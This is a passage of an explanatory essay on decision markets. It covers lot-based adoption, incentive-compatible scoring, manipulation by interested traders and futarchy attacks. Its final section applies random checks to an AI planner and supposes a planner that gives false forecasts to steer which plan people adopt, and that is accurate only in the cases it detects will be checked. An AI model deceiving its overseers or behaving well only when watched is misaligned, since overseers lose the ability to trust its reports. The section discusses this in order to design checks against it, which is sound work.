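A different scheme pays out only on the random decisions. In one proposal, the organiser refunds all bets 99.9% of the time, and the board then chooses freely, using the prices if it likes. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, a lot picks one of the options and the bets on that option stand. With two equally likely options, a trader who pays x for a contract on survival with the plan can expect a profit of

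0.001 × 0.5 × [P(survival | do(adopted)) − x].

The price should therefore settle at 0.77. In 2022, Dynomight suggested a version of this in which organisers gather proposals for a hundred randomised trials, run five of them at random, pay the people who predicted those results, refund everyone else and use the predictions. Dynomight's later proof that no payout rule can remove the distortion does not apply here, because a low price no longer guarantees a refund.

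Traders who care only about their bets have no reason to bid according to what the board's choice would reveal, because they gain and lose nothing in the cases where the board uses the prices. The critic is therefore wrong to object that if boards use the prices in any regular way, these traders will take this into account and make the prices evidential again. The objection is much stronger for traders who want a particular decision.

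The scheme's obvious drawback is that few people will research a bet that will almost certainly be cancelled. If an organiser would normally offer $10,000 to attract informed traders, a 0.1% chance of that money is worth $10. The proposed solution is to offer $10 million, which the organiser gets back 99.9% of the time, so the average cost is still $10,000. An insurer might take on the risk for slightly more than that. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance mechanism that transfers the market creator's risk to a third party. An insurer covering a thousand independent markets should expect one payout, and reserves for four would be enough more than 99% of the time.

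An organiser with a thousand questions could also open all the markets at once and announce that only one, drawn at random, will count. Traders could then use the same money in every market. They would still have to stake about a thousand times as much as usual to earn the same average profit, and most people would want extra pay for that risk.

### Why every option needs some chance

Computer scientists studied the same problem by asking when an expert has a reason to be honest. In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule makes honest forecasting an expert's best strategy in a decision market that always picks the option with the best forecast.

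*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecasts a 2/3 chance of a profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The market pays her for improving on the previous forecast for whichever option the company builds. If she is honest, the company builds wind, and she earns nothing because she has not improved wind's forecast. If she corrects the solar forecast but falsely claims that wind can never make a profit, the company builds solar, the worse investment, and she expects to earn 2/9.

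Their remedy has two parts. The company gives every option some chance, and it divides each payment by the chance of the option it actually chose. With d for the chance of each option and "gain" for the expert's expected improvement on that option's forecast, she can expect

Σ d × (gain / d) = Σ gain.

The probabilities cancel, so she can't earn more by changing them. Suppose the company builds its favourite option with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1.

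| Expert's report | Always build the favourite | Favourite 90% of the time | Favourite 90% of the time, payments divided by the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| False claim about wind | 0.22 | 0.17 | −0.10 |

The middle column shows that randomising without the division is not enough. The division is the same as counting each surviving adopter in the rescue example as several firms, except that here the company knows the chances exactly because it set them. It can set them after seeing the final forecasts, but the draw must then depend only on those chances, or the company's private information will again affect which forecasts count.

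In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that a decision market can give experts honest incentives if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The reason is much the same as in Dynomight's proof. If the company will never build wind, an expert's beliefs about wind cannot affect the payment she expects. Incentives are honest in this sense if an expert who considers only her current forecast does best by reporting what she believes. If she will trade again later, she may still gain by misleading others first and then correcting them.

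As the smallest chance given to an unwanted option approaches zero, the company's largest possible payment grows without limit, although the average payment to experts stays the same. If an expert could earn at most $10,000 before the division and the company can afford to pay $1 million, every option needs a chance of at least 1%.

### Traders who want a particular decision

All of these results assume that traders have no interest in which option wins. The critic's example of someone who does is a bad contractor, Pork, Inc., competing with an honest one for a government contract. A 1% lot decides which bets stand. Otherwise the organiser refunds them, and officials give the contract to the firm with the higher price 80% of the time. If Pork keeps its price higher, it wins this way with probability 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, while its bets stand with probability 0.005. With B for the value of the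 contract and L for the money it would lose if its bets stood, its average gain is

0.792B − 0.005L.

This is positive until L reaches about 158 times the value of the contract.

Other traders can profit from Pork's inflated price, but they have to bet much more than usual to stop the manipulation. Suppose Pork keeps its price 10 cents too high by buying contracts from everyone who will sell. It loses an average of 10 cents on each contract if the bet stands. Bets stand only 0.5% of the time under this scheme, compared with 80% in an ordinary decision market with the same officials, so opponents would have to sell 160 times as many contracts to make the manipulation equally expensive. Defenders of the scheme reply that traders would sell that many, because the larger subsidies make doing so equally profitable on average. This seems right for traders with unlimited capital and no fear of loss,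 but a market with a few small traders would be easy to manipulate.

Refunding bets encourages manipulation even when adoption isn't decided at random. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that bettors neither gain nor lose money on options nobody carries out. With a 99% refund rate, this applies to nearly every bet.

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* examines similar attacks on organisations that approve a proposal if traders expect it to raise the price of the organisation's digital token. In one example, a proposer asks for $600,000 for an advertising campaign. The campaign has a 20% chance of including a valuable promotion by a large exchange, which would make it worth $1.2 million. Otherwise it will be worth $100,000. On average it loses $280,000, but it can still pass, because approval is more likely if news of the promotion arrives during trading.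 For this case, the post recommends sometimes deciding by lot, with bets standing only when the decision is random.

Randomising adoption does not help with every attack. In another example, a firm asks for a $500,000 grant for services worth $100,000 and threatens to withdraw them if the organisation refuses. Traders expect the token to be worth 0.99 if the grant passes and 0.965 if it fails. These are correct causal forecasts, so randomising would not change them. The organisation may still do better by refusing all such demands, so that nobody has a reason to make them. The post concludes that someone trusted has to screen proposals, but admits that these reviewers could let their own bad proposals through.

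### Dangerous plans and reluctant boards

Deciding by lot sometimes means carrying out a plan that nobody wants. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 0.1% chance of deciding by lot between two equally likely options, one of which would ruin it. The ruinous plan has a 0.05% chance of being carried out this way, so the average loss is $5 million. If a thousand such firms each did this once, there would be a 39% chance of ruining at least one of them. An organiser can give a plan that looks terrible a smaller chance, but must then raise the payments in proportion to get traders to study it equally carefully. For a plan that could do irreversible harm on a large scale, the only acceptable chance may be zero, and the lot then provides no forecast.

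Boards may also refuse to obey the lot. In an earlier paper by Chen and colleagues, a manager choosing between two software developers must be willing to risk hiring the slower one. Chen and colleagues call this "simply not credible behavior". The lot is useless if traders expect the board to follow it only when the board agrees with the result, and to refund their bets otherwise. If the lot selects the rescue plan but a firm's board goes ahead only when it would have adopted the plan anyway, the bets stand only for the usual kind of adopter, and the price falls back to 0.57.

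Boards that obey reluctantly are a different problem, since they may carry out the plan badly, as they might under any other order. Randomisation also works only for decisions that the organiser controls. A company that fears a lawsuit from a competitor can't randomise whether the competitor sues, and it can randomise whether it tries to win a contract but not whether it succeeds.

A board that won't randomise at all can ask one expert for a recommendation instead. Chen and colleagues (2014) show how to pay the expert so that she does best by recommending the option the board would prefer given what she knows. The board can then always follow her advice. The paper leaves open how to extend the method to several experts, so it does not replace a market.

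### Rejecting accepted plans at random

In 2006, Hanson described a decision maker who rolls two dice and, if both show a one, flips a coin to decide whether to change policy. Prices conditional on a double one and a particular coin result would then be causal forecasts. More recently, on Overcoming Bias, he suggested a less disruptive method, in which a government would randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept, but never adopt one it would otherwise refuse. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change, though estimates of what happens with it could still be biased.

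A reader asked whether the prices would also have to be conditional on the rejection being random, and the rescue example suggests that they would. Of the 380 firms whose boards accept the plan, the random draw stops 19. These join the 620 that refused it, and the survival rate of all firms without the plan falls only from 0.82 to 0.81. A separate price for firms that accepted the plan but were stopped by the draw would be 0.39. The price for firms that accepted it and went ahead is 0.57, so the difference correctly gives the plan's benefit among willing adopters as 18 points.

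Separate prices would also show that the bronze bull lowers expected welfare, which would be 92 if the bull goes ahead and 94 if the lot cancels it. Approval is still a sign of good times, but equally so in both cases. The advertising campaign is harder to assess, because news of the promotion makes approval more likely and also makes the campaign more valuable. The difference between the two prices would then measure the campaign's effect in the cases where it passes, which can be much better than its effect overall. The comparison also cannot show whether the government refuses plans that would have helped.

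Randomly rejecting plans does little harm only if doing nothing is safe. The critic observes that what counts as adopting or rejecting a plan depends on what people regard as business as usual. Randomly cancelling one bailout in twenty, for example, could be extremely expensive in a financial crisis.

### Two trials on one person

There is very little practical evidence about any of these schemes. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026), a research plan for group decisions, still describes using such markets for real decisions as a hard problem.

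*0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* (niplav and Claude+, 2024) reports a small test. niplav opened play-money markets on the results of possible randomised self-experiments, then ran two of the experiments, one on the Pomodoro method of working in timed intervals and one on vitamin D₃. The markets' logarithmic scores were −0.326 and −0.333, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 0.72. This is better than guessing, since giving every yes-or-no question a probability of one half would score −0.69.

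Two results cannot establish much. niplav calculated how much, but admits choosing the statistical assumptions to get an attractive answer, so the calculation is not serious evidence. The post's title gives 0.836 bits of evidence, while the output printed in the post gives 0.868, or odds of 1.8 to 1. The test also had no ordinary conditional market for comparison, so it can't show whether randomising made the prices more accurate. It does suggest that traders will forecast the results of small trials if someone provides a modest subsidy.

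### Checking an AI planner by lot

A developer could check an AI planner's forecasts in the same way. The planner would forecast the result of every option. In some cases, the developer would then choose an option at random and compare the forecast for that option with what happens. This would provide the evidence about a plan's effects that Armstrong's counterfactual oracle lacks.

The check needs many similar decisions. The developer would need results from about a hundred firms assigned to adopt the rescue plan to tell fairly reliably whether 0.57 or 0.77 is the better forecast. If a random draw decides 5% of cases and picks adoption half the time, it takes 4,000 firms to get a hundred such results. Randomising on this scale is realistic for small, frequent decisions, such as which reminder to send a patient, but not for dismissing a chief executive. A planner that passes the check for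 reminders may still confuse the two forecasts when advising a board, because the people in its training data had different reasons for acting in the two cases.

Large rewards are easier to give to AI systems than to traders, because a developer can multiply a training reward by a thousand at no expense, although rare and very large rewards can make learning erratic. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) simulated learning agents that forecast in a decision market. It reports that the market could improve decisions without requiring the agents to share their information directly. It also reports that choosing actions at random gives the agents proper incentives to report accurately, whereas they can manipulate a rule that always picks the action with the best forecast.

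A planner that cares which plan people adopt would be in the same position as Pork, Inc. If the developer checks only 1% of the planner's forecasts, a false one that gets its preferred plan adopted will usually go unpenalised. The planner could do even better by recognising which cases will be decided at random and being accurate only in those. The developer should therefore make the random draw after the planner has committed to its forecasts, using a source of randomness that the planner can neither see nor influence.
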